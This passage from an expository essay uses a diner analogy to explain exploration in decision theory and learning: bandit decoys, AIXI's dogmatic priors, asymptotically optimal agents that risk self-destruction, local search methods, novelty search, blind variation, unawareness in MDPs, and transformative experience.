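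Suppose the only other candidate is Ben, whose chicken is worth 0.7 and whose curry is worth 0.3. If the diner wrongly thinks Ben is cooking, she orders chicken. After enough plates, she notices that they average 0.6 instead of 0.7, concludes that Ana is cooking, and switches to the curry. Suppose instead that the other candidate is Carl, whose chicken is worth 0.6 and whose curry is worth 0.3. If she wrongly thinks Carl is cooking, she also orders chicken, but it averages the 0.6 she expects, so she keeps ordering it and never discovers her mistake.

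Slivkins and his co-authors call a possibility like Carl a decoy. A decoy is a way the world might be in which the best option is one that is actually inferior, and in which that option has the same average reward as in reality. They prove that if there is no decoy, the greedy agent's total shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. If there is a decoy and the agent starts with one trial of each option, it has some chance of choosing the option that is best in the decoy in every later round, so its expected shortfall grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

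The theorem assumes that there are finitely many options and possibilities, that one of the possibilities is true, that each possibility has a single best option, and that payoffs follow a bell curve around their averages. The chance of getting stuck can be very small. When there is no decoy, greedy choice succeeds, but so does any other method that avoids options it has confidently identified as inferior and whose average payoffs it already knows.

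Decoys are common. Slivkins and colleagues studied several standard payoff structures, such as payoffs that vary linearly with some feature of the option, or similar payoffs for similar options. Greedy choice fails in almost all of these problems. It does better when circumstances vary from one choice to the next and payoffs depend linearly on them. For instance, a doctor whose patients differ widely may find that different treatments look best for different patients, and so gather evidence about all the treatments while giving each patient the one that seems best.

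This problem arises in practice in online shops, where each customer reads the reviews and buys what looks best. A good product with an unlucky first review may never get a second one. Every customer may be acting sensibly by her own utility function, since she would bear the risk of a trial and mostly strangers would benefit. But customers would do better as a group if some of them tried unreviewed products. The case for extra exploration is stronger here than for the lone diner, because the people who decide against trying a product aren't the ones who lose from that decision.

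### Priors that forbid the first trial

The diner in the restaurant with Carl has tasted both dishes, but an agent with a sufficiently pessimistic prior may never try anything new. The best-known theorem about this concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts by giving nonzero probability to every world that a computer program could simulate, updates on what it observes, and follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. Even so, it may never find the best policy.

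An optimal agent can stop exploring too early. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that for any computable policy, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small number ε. The paper calls such a prior dogmatic.

The construction starts with any ordinary prior of AIXI's kind and adds one world. This world behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but the first deviation permanently reduces all rewards to 0. The new prior gives this world a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and divides the rest among the original possibilities. If ε is 0.1, the agent is 91 percent sure that any deviation will end all rewards. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most about 0.09. If the policy is to order the chicken at every meal and the chicken is worth 0.6,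 the agent orders it because 0.6 is more than it could expect from deviating.

Ordering chicken never weakens this belief, because the punishing world and the original prior make the same predictions about what happens if the agent keeps ordering it. The punishing world acts as a decoy even though this agent plans ahead and draws every correct conclusion from what it sees.

The proof requires bounded rewards, finitely many actions and observations, and discounting that gives the whole future a finite weight. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy is uniquely optimal for some prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to more cases by giving every possible world a twin that punishes deviation.

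Leike and Hutter built these priors to produce this effect, and they don't show that a more natural prior would do the same. But their theorem shows that an agent that explores exactly as much as its prior and utility function justify may not explore at all. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions adding exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy. A Thompson sampling agent draws one world from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that world were the real one. Sooner or later it will draw a world without the punishment and deviate, even though its beliefs as a whole imply that deviating is a very bad bet.

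### What a guarantee would require

Someone who finds lock-in unacceptable might demand a guarantee that, whatever the true success rates are, the agent's share of suboptimal choices tends to zero with probability 1.

In a bandit problem, this means that a policy must keep trying every option forever. Suppose that after some record of good and bad plates, a policy never orders a certain dish again. Unless the dish is always good or always bad, it has some chance of producing that record even if it is the best on the menu. The policy would then never order the best dish again, so it doesn't satisfy the guarantee.

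But the trials needn't be random. The timetable with trials on visits 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on keeps testing every dish, so by the law of large numbers each dish's record converges to its true success rate. After some point, the best dish has the best record and the diner orders it on all unscheduled visits. If the only dishes are the chicken, with a success rate of 0.6, and a curry, with a rate of 0.8, then 10,000 visits include 100 scheduled trials, half of them of the chicken. Those 50 plates of chicken give her about 10 fewer good meals than 50 plates of curry would, out of a total of roughly 8,000.

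An epsilon-greedy diner whose ε stays at 0.1 also tries both dishes forever, but she orders the chicken for 5 percent of her meals even when she is practically certain that the curry is better. To satisfy the guarantee, she must let ε shrink, but slowly enough that she never stops trying either dish. The result depends on how her trials become less frequent, and choosing them at random doesn't help.

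The timetable works because there are finitely many dishes with fixed success rates, each plate is independent of the others, and no malicious cook spoils the scheduled meals. A guarantee for every computable world can't rely on these conditions, since one of those worlds contains the cook. Random trials at a shrinking rate aren't enough either. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t may never learn about something it can observe only at increasingly rare moments. If the probability shrinks more slowly, the agent may still miss even rarer events.

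Some agents do have a guarantee that holds in all computable worlds. In its strong form, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best still achievable, while in its weak form this is true only on average over time. One agent with the weak guarantee uses a version of Thompson sampling. Another, BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, which gradually falls. According to Cohen and his co-authors, it then follows the plan it expects to learn the most from, so an agent can have the weak guarantee while exploring deliberately rather than at random.

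An agent called Inq has the strong guarantee. It is more likely to undertake a stretch of exploration the more it expects to learn from it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves the guarantee for agents with a bounded planning horizon and leaves open whether more farsighted agents can achieve it. Inq doesn't consider whether what it learns will make up for the lost reward, so it will sometimes explore when an agent maximising expected utility would not.

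### What happens to an agent that tries everything

Much of the theory of machine learning assumes that an agent can reach any situation from any other, as in the corridor and the mazes, where a wrong move only wasted time. The guarantee becomes dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the true world, an agent with the strong guarantee will cause any given event, including its own destruction, with probability 1, unless the event becomes inaccessible to it.

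Suppose a diner has eaten a dish of wild mushrooms ten times without benefit. There is a computable world that has been exactly like hers so far, but in which the eleventh plate brings perfect meals forever. If she is guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable world, she has to eat the eleventh plate. The same reasoning applies to the twelfth. If each plate has a one in 1,000 chance of killing her, her chance of surviving 5,000 plates is below 1 percent, and it approaches zero as she continues.

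The true world must offer no course of action that brings the agent permanently close to the highest possible reward. Otherwise the agent might have nothing better to gain and could stop exploring. (The three agents just described try everything even without this condition.) An event counts as accessible only if the agent keeps getting into some recognisable situation in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent as incapacitated if its destruction stops being accessible in this sense, because a capable agent in the real world would nearly always have some way to destroy itself. They prove the same result for agents with the weak guarantee, but only for situations that make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

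The theorem is consistent with the guarantee because, under the guarantee, an agent is judged only against what it can still achieve from its present position. A diner who has been poisoned and can get no more good meals is doing as well as anyone could in her situation. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than it seems, and an agent may have to give up nearly everything to satisfy it.

The danger comes from trying everything again and again, whether the agent explores by chance, by timetable or by calculation. An agent that maximises expected utility has no need to do this. In one of the paper's examples, such an agent can take a reward of 0.5 at every step, or press a button that gives nothing now but might one day start to give a reward of 1 forever. The agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the button will never give a reward, and a 25 percent chance that it does so from the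 start. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing it once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59. But if the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103. Another press would then be worth less than 0.46, so the agent never presses it again.

An agent that stops exploring may miss a lifetime of perfect rewards, just as the first diner missed the better dish. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop when further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

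Adding exploration to overcome a dogmatic prior is also risky. An agent that expects eternal punishment for deviating from a policy can't test that belief without deviating. Extra exploration would correct the belief if it is false, but would bring on the punishment if it is true. Someone who knows that the world has no such traps can safely add the exploration, but an agent with that knowledge would have a better prior and would be willing to explore on its own.

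Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, with a more modest guarantee. Mentee never explores by itself, but it may let a mentor choose its next actions, and it is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. The proof requires a bounded planning horizon and a mentor whose way of acting is among the possibilities Mentee considers. Mentee is safe only if the mentor avoids disasters. A diner who explored like this would avoid the mushrooms if her mentor did, but she might eat chicken for the rest of her life if her mentor never ordered the new dish.

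## Outcomes the search does not reach or the agent has not thought of

A diner can give up a good dish after trying one bad plate. An agent can also miss an option it has never tried, even one it would rank first on sight, because its search doesn't reach that option or because it hasn't thought of it. This happened to the diner who improved her bowl one part at a time and to the one who didn't know about the cooks' fish soup. Eating more of the dishes they knew wouldn't have helped either of them, so it may seem that only an accident could have.

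### Getting off the wrong peak

Suppose a kitchen can make a curry at ten levels of heat, and a diner can judge any level perfectly once she considers it. She likes curry fairly mild or very hot, but not in between.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

She starts at level 1 and, as with the bowls, keeps moving to the better neighbour. Computer scientists call this hill-climbing. She stops at level 4 because levels 3 and 5 are both worse. To get from this local optimum to level 9, she would first have to accept levels 5, 6 and 7, each worse than the one before.

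She could consider all ten levels, but she can't consider all 390,625 bowls. Hill-climbing is sensible if bowls that resemble a good one tend to be good too. In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky stresses that this is knowledge about the options. Hill-climbing wouldn't work if the neighbours of a good option were no more likely to be good than any others. Hill-climbing doesn't need randomness, since some versions examine every neighbour and take the best.

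One remedy is to pick a new starting level at random whenever a climb ends, climb again, and keep the best result. Levels 7 to 10 all lead to level 9, so the diner needs 2.5 climbs on average to reach it, and five climbs are enough 92 percent of the time. The random jump alone would leave her worse off on average, because a random level is worth 4.6 and she already has 6. She gains because she can climb from wherever she lands, which raises the average to 7.2, and can go back to level 4 if she ends up no better off.

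The draw only picks the starting points, and she could pick them without it. If she started at levels 1, 4, 7 and 10 in turn, her third climb would reach level 9. It helps her to notice that she has nothing more to learn from the neighbours of level 4. Yudkowsky remarks that biological species often stay on a local optimum because evolution has no mind and so can't notice that it keeps testing the same genes.

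Simulated annealing gets off a peak by sometimes accepting a worse option. The diner picks a neighbouring level at random and moves there if it is better. If it is worse by Δ, she moves there with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that starts high and gradually falls. From level 4 to level 7, each level is worse than the one before, by 1, 2 and 2. If she picks these three levels in succession, she accepts all three with probability e^(−5/T), which is about 37 percent when T is 5 but less than 1 percent when T is 1.

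She is less likely to go back, because the way from level 9 down to level 7 involves losses of 5 and 3. When T is 1, she is about 20 times less likely to accept it than the way down from level 4. This difference comes from the formula and makes her likely to end up on the higher peak. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer whose search works badly changes the formula that sets the odds rather than looking for a purer source of randomness.

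Tabu search does the same job without randomness. It forbids returning to recent positions and otherwise takes the best neighbour, even if it is worse than the current position. At level 4 the diner has just come from level 3, so she has to go on to level 5. She would then like to go back to level 4, but that is forbidden, so she continues through levels 6, 7 and 8 and reaches level 9 on her eighth move. On a row like this, she only has to remember the level she has just left. Among the bowls, which have 32 neighbours each, she would need to remember more positions to avoid going in circles.

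| Method | How it leaves level 4 | What chance decides | What knowledge it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random restarts | Begins a new climb elsewhere | The starting level | The last climb is over, and good levels have good neighbours |
| Simulated annealing | Sometimes accepts a worse level | Which neighbour to consider and whether to accept a loss | How large each loss is |
| Tabu search | Takes the best level it may still visit | Nothing | Where it has just been |

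She could also consider bowls that differ more from her own. Another guest's bowl, which she would have ranked first, differed from hers in three parts. Only 4,064 bowls, about 1 percent of the total, differ from hers in at most three parts. If she considered them all, she would certainly find that bowl or a better one. But she has to guess how many parts of the better bowl differ from hers, and if the answer is six, she will have wasted her time.

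None of these methods works on every problem. When there are many low peaks, simulated annealing and tabu search can both miss the highest one, and restarts take a very long time if hardly any starting points lead up to it. But an agent that knows it is stuck can respond deliberately. Choosing an option at random is one convenient way to do this, and the agent can use its existing utility function to judge whether the result is an improvement.

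### When getting closer leads away from the goal

A woven finger trap tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together before you can get out. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use the trap to illustrate what they call deception. A problem is deceptive if the score meant to guide a search towards the goal steers it away, so that a reasonable search following the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time.

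They studied this with simulated robots in mazes that have dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network controlled how each robot turned and moved, based on the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. The researchers were searching for a network that could steer a robot to the goal within a fixed time, rather than for a path through the maze. Their program started with very simple networks and repeatedly made randomly changed copies, favouring the networks with the highest scores and gradually allowing them to grow.

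They compared three ways of scoring a network. Under the objective, a robot scored higher the closer it was to the goal, in a straight line, when its time ran out. In the control condition, its score was a random number. In novelty search, the score depended on how far the robot's final position was from the final positions of other robots:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the robot's final position, and the μ's are the k nearest final positions among those of the current robots and an archive of earlier positions that were unusual when they were reached. A robot scored low if it stopped in a crowded corner and high if it stopped where no robot had stopped before. The formula does not include the goal. The program checked separately whether a robot had reached it, and stopped when one had.

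| Maze | Runs | Solved with novelty | Solved with the objective | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | – |

In the medium maze, selecting robots for their closeness to the goal worked, but it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 when selecting for novelty. In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can approach it, and selecting robots for closeness worked no better than selecting them at random. The paper reports three successes for closeness in the hard maze in one passage and four in a later one.

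The changes to the networks were random in all three conditions, so randomness can't explain why novelty search did so much better. It did better because of which networks the program kept. With random scores, the program could lose a network that had steered its robot into a new corridor and go back to breeding networks whose robots got stuck in familiar corners. Novelty search kept the network that found the new corridor because it had a record of where earlier robots had ended up.

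The program also did not aim at the goal. Suppose the diner at level 4 of the curry scale looked only for levels she hadn't considered yet. She would go on to levels 5, 6 and 7 because they were new, even though her utilities made them look like steps in the wrong direction, and she would reach level 9 without aiming for it. She would also go past level 9 if she didn't stop to check what she had found.

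Novelty search needs a limit on how many new things there are to do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could get high scores by stopping at new places in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this maze in only 5 of 100 runs, which was not significantly better than search guided by the objective.

Novelty search also needs a suitable description of behaviour. Lehman and Stanley described a robot by its final position, which ignores the route but includes what matters for reaching a goal. In another test, they described a robot only by its distance from the goal, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance counted as alike, even if one was in a dead end and the other had found the way round. The researchers therefore put their knowledge of the problem into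 the search when they chose the description, though they did not specify which places led to the goal.

Novelty search still worked after other changes to how it described behaviour and how many earlier robots it stored. Recording each robot's position at 200 moments instead of only at the end enlarged the space of behaviours, but the search still solved the maze without a significant loss of speed. The researchers suggest that starting with simple networks helps, because chaotic behaviour usually takes a complicated network and so comes late. A very coarse description, which divided the maze into 16 squares, made the search about three times slower but still far better than following the objective. Novelty search also solved the hard maze in all 40 runs when its archive had room for only 250 earlier robots, so the archive does not have to keep growing.

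### Whether ambitious goals get in their own way

Lehman and Stanley argue more generally that as a goal becomes more ambitious, it becomes harder to say in advance which intermediate steps lead to it, and a score for progress becomes more likely to reward the wrong ones. They illustrate this with a two-legged robot learning to walk. A score for distance may reward the robot that falls the farthest, although falling far is not a step towards walking. A search for novelty soon runs out of new ways to fall, so it has to find robots that stay up. In their experiments, it produced robots that walked significantly farther than those selected for distance.

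In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) suggest that searching for a fixed objective may limit what anyone can achieve. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ask whether just setting an objective does hidden harm. They point to two searches that produced results without an objective chosen at the start: natural evolution and Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by picking the ones they like.

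An objective in this literature is a score for progress, which is different from a utility function. Somebody who wants a robot to reach the goal has a utility function that ranks success above failure. That function can't guide the search on its own because it ranks every failed robot equally low, as in the corridor with its single reward at the end. The researchers added straight-line distance to guide the search, and in the hard maze it was a bad measure of progress. Its failure doesn't show that having a utility function makes an agent do worse by its own standards, which would be a reason to doubt deliberate exploration.

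The experiments show that taking whatever looks closest to the goal can be a mistake. An agent that suspects this can choose novelty search as its policy in order to reach the goal, just as someone who knows how a finger trap works pushes her fingers together to get out.

She could also look for a better measure. In the hard maze, the remaining distance along the corridors would be a much better guide than the distance through the walls. Lehman and Stanley would reply that a designer needs a map to calculate it, and that nobody has a map for very ambitious goals. They object for the same reason to training a program on a series of easier tasks, which can work but requires someone to know the intermediate steps.

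This reply is fair, but it doesn't show that searching without a measure of progress is better in general. The medium maze also had dead ends, and there the search guided by the objective succeeded in every run, while the search using random scores failed in almost half. Intermediate methods still reward progress but make similar candidates compete mainly with each other, so that one promising dead end doesn't take over the search. Lehman and Stanley object that these methods can still fail if misleading peaks are everywhere. They also say that novelty search doesn't solve every problem, and the results from the maze without outer walls support this.

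### Whether discovery has to be blind

The cooks' fish soup wasn't on the menu, so the diner can't find it by drawing dishes from the menu at random. She would have to draw from a larger set that contains it. She could pick letters and spaces at random and ask for whatever they spell, but "fish soup" would come up only about once in 7.6 trillion nine-character strings.

Donald Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention concerns this situation. In 1960 he argued that people who go beyond what is already known have to go blindly, because if they knew beforehand which attempt would succeed, making it would teach them nothing new. On this view, discoveries come from attempts made without that knowledge, and people keep the ones that turn out well. Campbell held that such a process is behind every genuine increase in knowledge, including those that seem to come from insight.

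*Without Miracles* considers the charge that Campbell's claim is true by definition, like the statement that bachelors are unmarried, and so could never be wrong. It replies that a theory can be stated as a tautology without being false, and that Campbell also put his claim in bolder, testable forms.

Much depends on what "blind" means, and people often take it to mean "random". *Human Creativity and AI* (2025), for instance, describes Campbell's variation as the random and unpredictable emergence of new ideas. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings that the debate has mixed up:

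- Variation is random if every possible attempt is equally likely.
- It is undirected if the factors that will decide whether an attempt succeeds have no influence on which attempts occur. Biologists mean this when they call mutation blind. Some genes mutate more often than others, so mutation isn't random in the sense of equal odds, but a mutation doesn't become likelier because it would be useful.
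- It is unjustified if nobody knows in advance that the attempt will work.

Suppose a cook can think of 1,000 combinations of ingredients, of which 10 are delicious. If he picks one with equal odds, he succeeds 1 percent of the time. If he knows enough about flavour to narrow them to 50 that include 8 of the delicious ones, he succeeds 16 percent of the time. He still doesn't know which of the 50 will work, so each attempt is unjustified. But his attempts are directed, because he uses the same knowledge of flavour to choose what to try and to judge the result.

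Campbell's argument shows that a discoverer's attempts are unjustified, but they may still be directed, since someone who can't tell which attempt will succeed may well know which ones are more likely to succeed. In response to criticism, Campbell explained in 1974 that he used "blind" to mean unjustified.

Critics say that creative people are usually in the cook's position. Kronfeldner gives the example of August Kekulé, the chemist who proposed that the benzene molecule forms a ring. His knowledge of chemistry helped him both to produce this idea and to judge it. Nobody knows exactly what went on in his mind, but she finds the same pattern in psychological research, where experts usually do better than novices at problems that need creative solutions. Even Alexander Fleming's lucky discovery of penicillin took someone who knew enough to see that it might be useful.

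*An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2013) likewise argues that expertise and remote associations bias what people come up with, and that we need not suppose people generate many candidates by chance. *Toward an Evolutionary-Predictive Foundation for Creativity* (2016) adds that if people's first ideas already anticipate what will succeed, selection has little left to explain. It concludes that, to that extent, Darwin's theory doesn't apply to creativity.

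*The Principle of Blind Variation* defends Campbell by arguing that the knowledge that guides an attempt is itself the result of earlier trial and error, so all knowledge goes back to blind attempts. That may be true of where knowledge came from, but an agent that now has the knowledge has no reason to search as if it didn't. *The trial-and-error method* defends him less strictly, arguing that the success of evolutionary theory shows only that blind variation is enough for evolution, not that it is necessary, since guided attempts also lead to progress if someone discards the failures.

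The psychologist Dean Simonton, the theory's best-known current defender, treats blindness as a matter of degree. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), he describes an idea by how likely it was to occur to the person, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. He concludes that the more sighted a thought is, the less creative it is. His 2022 update, *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, formally defines creative, sighted and blind variations.

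Kronfeldner objects that variation in the biologists' sense is either undirected or it isn't, so only guidance can come in degrees. But she notes that Simonton accepts that people's knowledge guides their problem solving, and she thinks the two sides largely agree on the facts and are arguing about whether to describe them in Darwinian terms. Only the facts matter to an agent deciding how to search. It should use whatever it knows to narrow down its attempts, and is blind only about the rest. The cook may choose among his 50 combinations by tossing a coin or try them in alphabetical order.

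### Deciding to look for unknown options

The diner can ask the waiter what the cooks eat instead of guessing what the kitchen makes off the menu. She chooses this question deliberately and can estimate what asking it is worth to her, although she has no idea what the answer will be.

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) model this precisely in *MDPs with Unawareness*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of repeated choice in which an agent moves between states. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to another, and each move earns a reward. The agent normally knows which actions exist, but here it knows only some of them and realises that there may be others. In every state it has an extra action called "explore", which may make it aware of a new action that it can then try. In chess, exploring means thinking, which uses up time even when it leads to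 nothing.

D(j, t) is the probability that the agent discovers something on try number t, if j actions remain undiscovered in its present state and all its earlier tries there have failed. If someone is looking for the power button on a new phone, this probability rises with every failure because fewer places are left to look. If she tests possible actions at random, it stays the same. If she is looking for a mathematical proof, it may fall, because the longer she fails, the more she suspects that there is no proof.

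The agent can learn to act near-optimally if, however small a shortfall and risk of failure we allow, its average reward eventually comes within that shortfall of the best policy's, apart from that risk. The best policy here may use actions that the agent didn't know at the start. Halpern and colleagues prove that whether it can do this depends on the sum

D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

If the sum grows without limit, the agent can learn to act near-optimally. It can't in some worlds consistent with everything it knows if the sum stays finite, no single try is certain to succeed, and these hidden actions might be better than the ones it has.

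Suppose a friend has told the diner that the kitchen makes exactly one dish off the menu and that it would be worth 0.8 to her, but refuses to say what it is. She has been eating chicken worth 0.6. The staff don't like to talk about their own food, and her chance of learning about the dish is 1/4 with the first question, 1/9 with the second, 1/16 with the third, and 1/(t + 1)² with question number t. The probability that she still doesn't know after t questions is

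(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

The probability that she still hasn't found out about the missing dish is 0.75 after one question, 0.545 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred. It never falls below one half, so she has a 50% chance of never finding out, even if she asks forever. She knows how many dishes there are and how good the missing one is, but she can't order it without knowing its name.

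If her chance with question t were 1/(t + 1) instead, it would still shrink towards zero, but more slowly. The probability of failure after t questions would then be 1/(t + 1). That is 10 percent after nine questions and 1 percent after 99, and she can make it as small as she likes by asking more. The sum of the chances now grows without limit, about as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries. Halpern and colleagues show that in such cases the time an agent needs grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/δ, where δ is the risk of failure it accepts. If the sum grows much more slowly, like the logarithm of a logarithm, the time can grow exponentially in 1/δ.

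The theorem doesn't distinguish between random and deliberate exploration. An agent that tests a finite set of possible actions at random has the same chance of success on each try, so the sum of its chances grows without limit and it can learn. If it tries them in order, like the combinations of a lock, its chance rises with every failure and it is sure to finish. Halpern and colleagues mention learning to fly a helicopter as a case where random tests are good enough, because one can divide the possible control movements into a finite number.

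The learning method URMAX treats actions it hasn't tried often enough as if they earned the highest possible reward, and it explores each state a calculated number of times before it stops looking for new actions there. Suppose there is a single state, each try has a 5 percent chance of revealing an action if one is left, and the agent accepts a total risk of failure of 5 percent. It then stops exploring after 88 tries, when the probability that it has missed a remaining action is about 1 percent. The method itself makes no random choices, and it doesn't need to know how many actions there are.

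The agent would also need to know a limit on the number of hidden actions if they became harder to find the more of them there were. Suppose the chance of a discovery on try t is 1/(t + j) when j actions are hidden. If the agent knows that at most ten are hidden, the probability that 90 tries miss them all is at most 10 percent. Without such a limit, there might be 810 hidden actions, and the probability that 90 tries miss them all would be 90 percent. Halpern and colleagues rule this out by assuming that more hidden actions never make a discovery less likely. The assumption is natural for searches in which finding any new action counts as a discovery.

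To decide whether to ask tonight, the diner can calculate the value of information as for any other trial, since a guarantee about the long run doesn't settle the question. Suppose she has ten meals left, including this one, and the embarrassment of each question lowers her utility by 0.05. Finding the dish would gain her 0.2 per meal, or 2 in total. The fifth question has a 1/36 chance of finding it and is therefore worth 0.056, slightly more than the 0.05 she loses by asking. The sixth is worth only 0.041. So she should ask five times and then stop, although she knows that the dish exists. Her chance of finding it by then is 5 in 12.

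She can do this even if her friend told her nothing about how good the dish is. If she thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and will go back to the chicken if the dish is worse, finding it gains her an average of 0.08 per meal, or 0.8 in total. Two questions are now worth asking, and a third only just breaks even. She can value the dish without knowing what it is because the calculation needs only the probability of a discovery and how much better off it would make her.

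The model gives the agent the probabilities of discovery, but a real agent has to estimate them. A diner might do so from experience, if questions like this have led to something new in a quarter of the restaurants where she has asked them. A scientist looking for a kind of theory that nobody has thought of has much less to go on, so her estimates may be little better than guesses, even if she calculates correctly from them. In the model, exploring also never changes the agent's state, so a failed attempt loses the agent some reward but does no lasting damage.

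All this applies only to an agent that suspects there is something to discover. Halpern and colleagues set aside agents that don't realize they are unaware of some actions, since those actions play no part in their decisions. A diner who thinks the printed menu is complete sees no point in asking what else there is. She may still get the soup if the waiter makes a mistake, or if she has a habit of asking questions that seem pointless.

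## When the utility function itself would have to change

The fish soup was good by the utility function the diner already had, but she ranked the tofu dish first only after she had come to care about farm animals. On the evening she turned down the tofu dish, no search could have led her to choose it. If chance can ever give an agent something that its utility function would never pick out, it should be in cases like this.

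People speak of changed wants in three different situations, and only the third requires a new utility function. A diner may discover that she enjoys a dish she had never tasted. She may dislike a dish at first and come to like it by eating it often. Or she may stop wanting what she wanted from a dinner and start wanting something else.

### Not knowing what you will enjoy

People who have eaten durian, a tropical fruit, say that it smells like dead rats, or that you will either love it or despise it. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, you can't learn from these reports what durian tastes like or how you will value the taste.

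Suppose a diner cares only about enjoying her meals. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she will love durian (worth 1) and a 70 percent chance that she will hate it (worth 0). She can always have chicken, which is worth 0.6. Trying durian once gives her 0.3 less enjoyment on average than chicken would, but it adds an average of 0.12 at every later meal, since she will switch to durian if she loves it. The trial therefore raises her expected total enjoyment if she has at least three meals left after it.

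Her utility function gives 1 to a meal she loves and 0 to one she hates, both before and after her first bite of durian. She learns from the bite which kind of meal durian is. She was uncertain about her own palate rather than about the kitchen, but the trial still has value of information, calculated in the same way.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this reasoning fails for some of the most important choices people make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what it is like, which you could only learn by having it, and also changes you as a person, for instance by changing your core preferences. Tasting durian probably does only the first. Paul's main example of both is having a first child. In Paul's view, someone who has no children can't know what being a parent will be like for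 her, so she can't assign it a utility and has no expected utility to maximise.

Many philosophers reply that she can know enough. She may have looked after a much younger brother, and she knows what going without sleep is like. The encyclopedia also describes research by Zimmerman and Ullman on how people judge unfamiliar things. For example, someone who sees a yellow grape for the first time can expect it to taste roughly like green and red ones. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that such resemblances often let us assign probabilities to how desirable we would find a new experience. They also imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe, so you can reasonably decide to look without any idea of what you will see.

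Suppose half of all mothers report that giving birth felt miraculous, but only a tenth of those who declined an epidural do. Moss argues that a woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply adopt the figure of one half, and that there may be other groups with different figures that she hasn't thought of. Moss concludes that she lacks knowledge of the probability. But an agent that maximises expected utility needs only a probability of its own, not knowledge in this sense. If the woman thinks she is as likely as not to decline the epidural, she can include that in her estimate.

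The philosopher Richard Pettigrew includes the uncertainty about utility in the calculation. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give an example in which having children has a utility of 2 for 40 percent of parents and 4 for the other 60 percent. A person who thinks she resembles these parents can use the average, 3.2. Isaacs objects that different people's utilities have no common scale, so nobody can sort parents into such groups without some further way of comparing their utilities.

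Someone deciding whether to have a child can sometimes choose without knowing what parenthood would feel like. Reuter and Messerli treat the decision as a weighted sum of several considerations. In one example, the partner's wishes count for 0.40, money for 0.35 and the feel of parenthood for 0.25. The partner wants a child, and money favours neither side, so its weight is split equally. Without the experience, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, not having one would score only 0.425. When Reuter and Messerli asked people how much each consideration mattered to them, the weight on the experience was usually low enough that they could decide without it. Chituc and colleagues suspect that people give the experience little weight because it is hard to judge, not because they don't care about it.

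Paul thinks these replies overlook authenticity. She wants people to make such choices by imagining the outcome for themselves, and other people's reports can't do that for them. Her own solution is to ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like. She calls the worth of that discovery its revelatory value. Strohmaier and Messerli see a tension here, because you can decide you want to find out without imagining what you will find, and by her account such a choice wouldn't be authentic.

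Revelatory value is something the agent wants now. A diner who wants to know what durian is like has a utility function that gives weight to finding out, just as the bored diner's gave weight to variety, and she may order it even at her last meal. Paul's challenge doesn't support tossing a coin either, because a person who can't assign a utility to parenthood also can't assign one to a fifty-fifty chance of it.

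There is also some doubt about how special these experiences are. Mathony and Messerli compared how well people predict their happiness after transformative events and after ordinary ones, and found similar error rates. Paul could object that a happiness score leaves out most of what matters in becoming a parent. But for an agent whose utility function is about happiness, the finding suggests that the usual methods for dealing with uncertainty work no worse here than elsewhere. The hardest cases are probably those like gaining a new sense, where a person has no similar experience to go by.

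### Forming a taste

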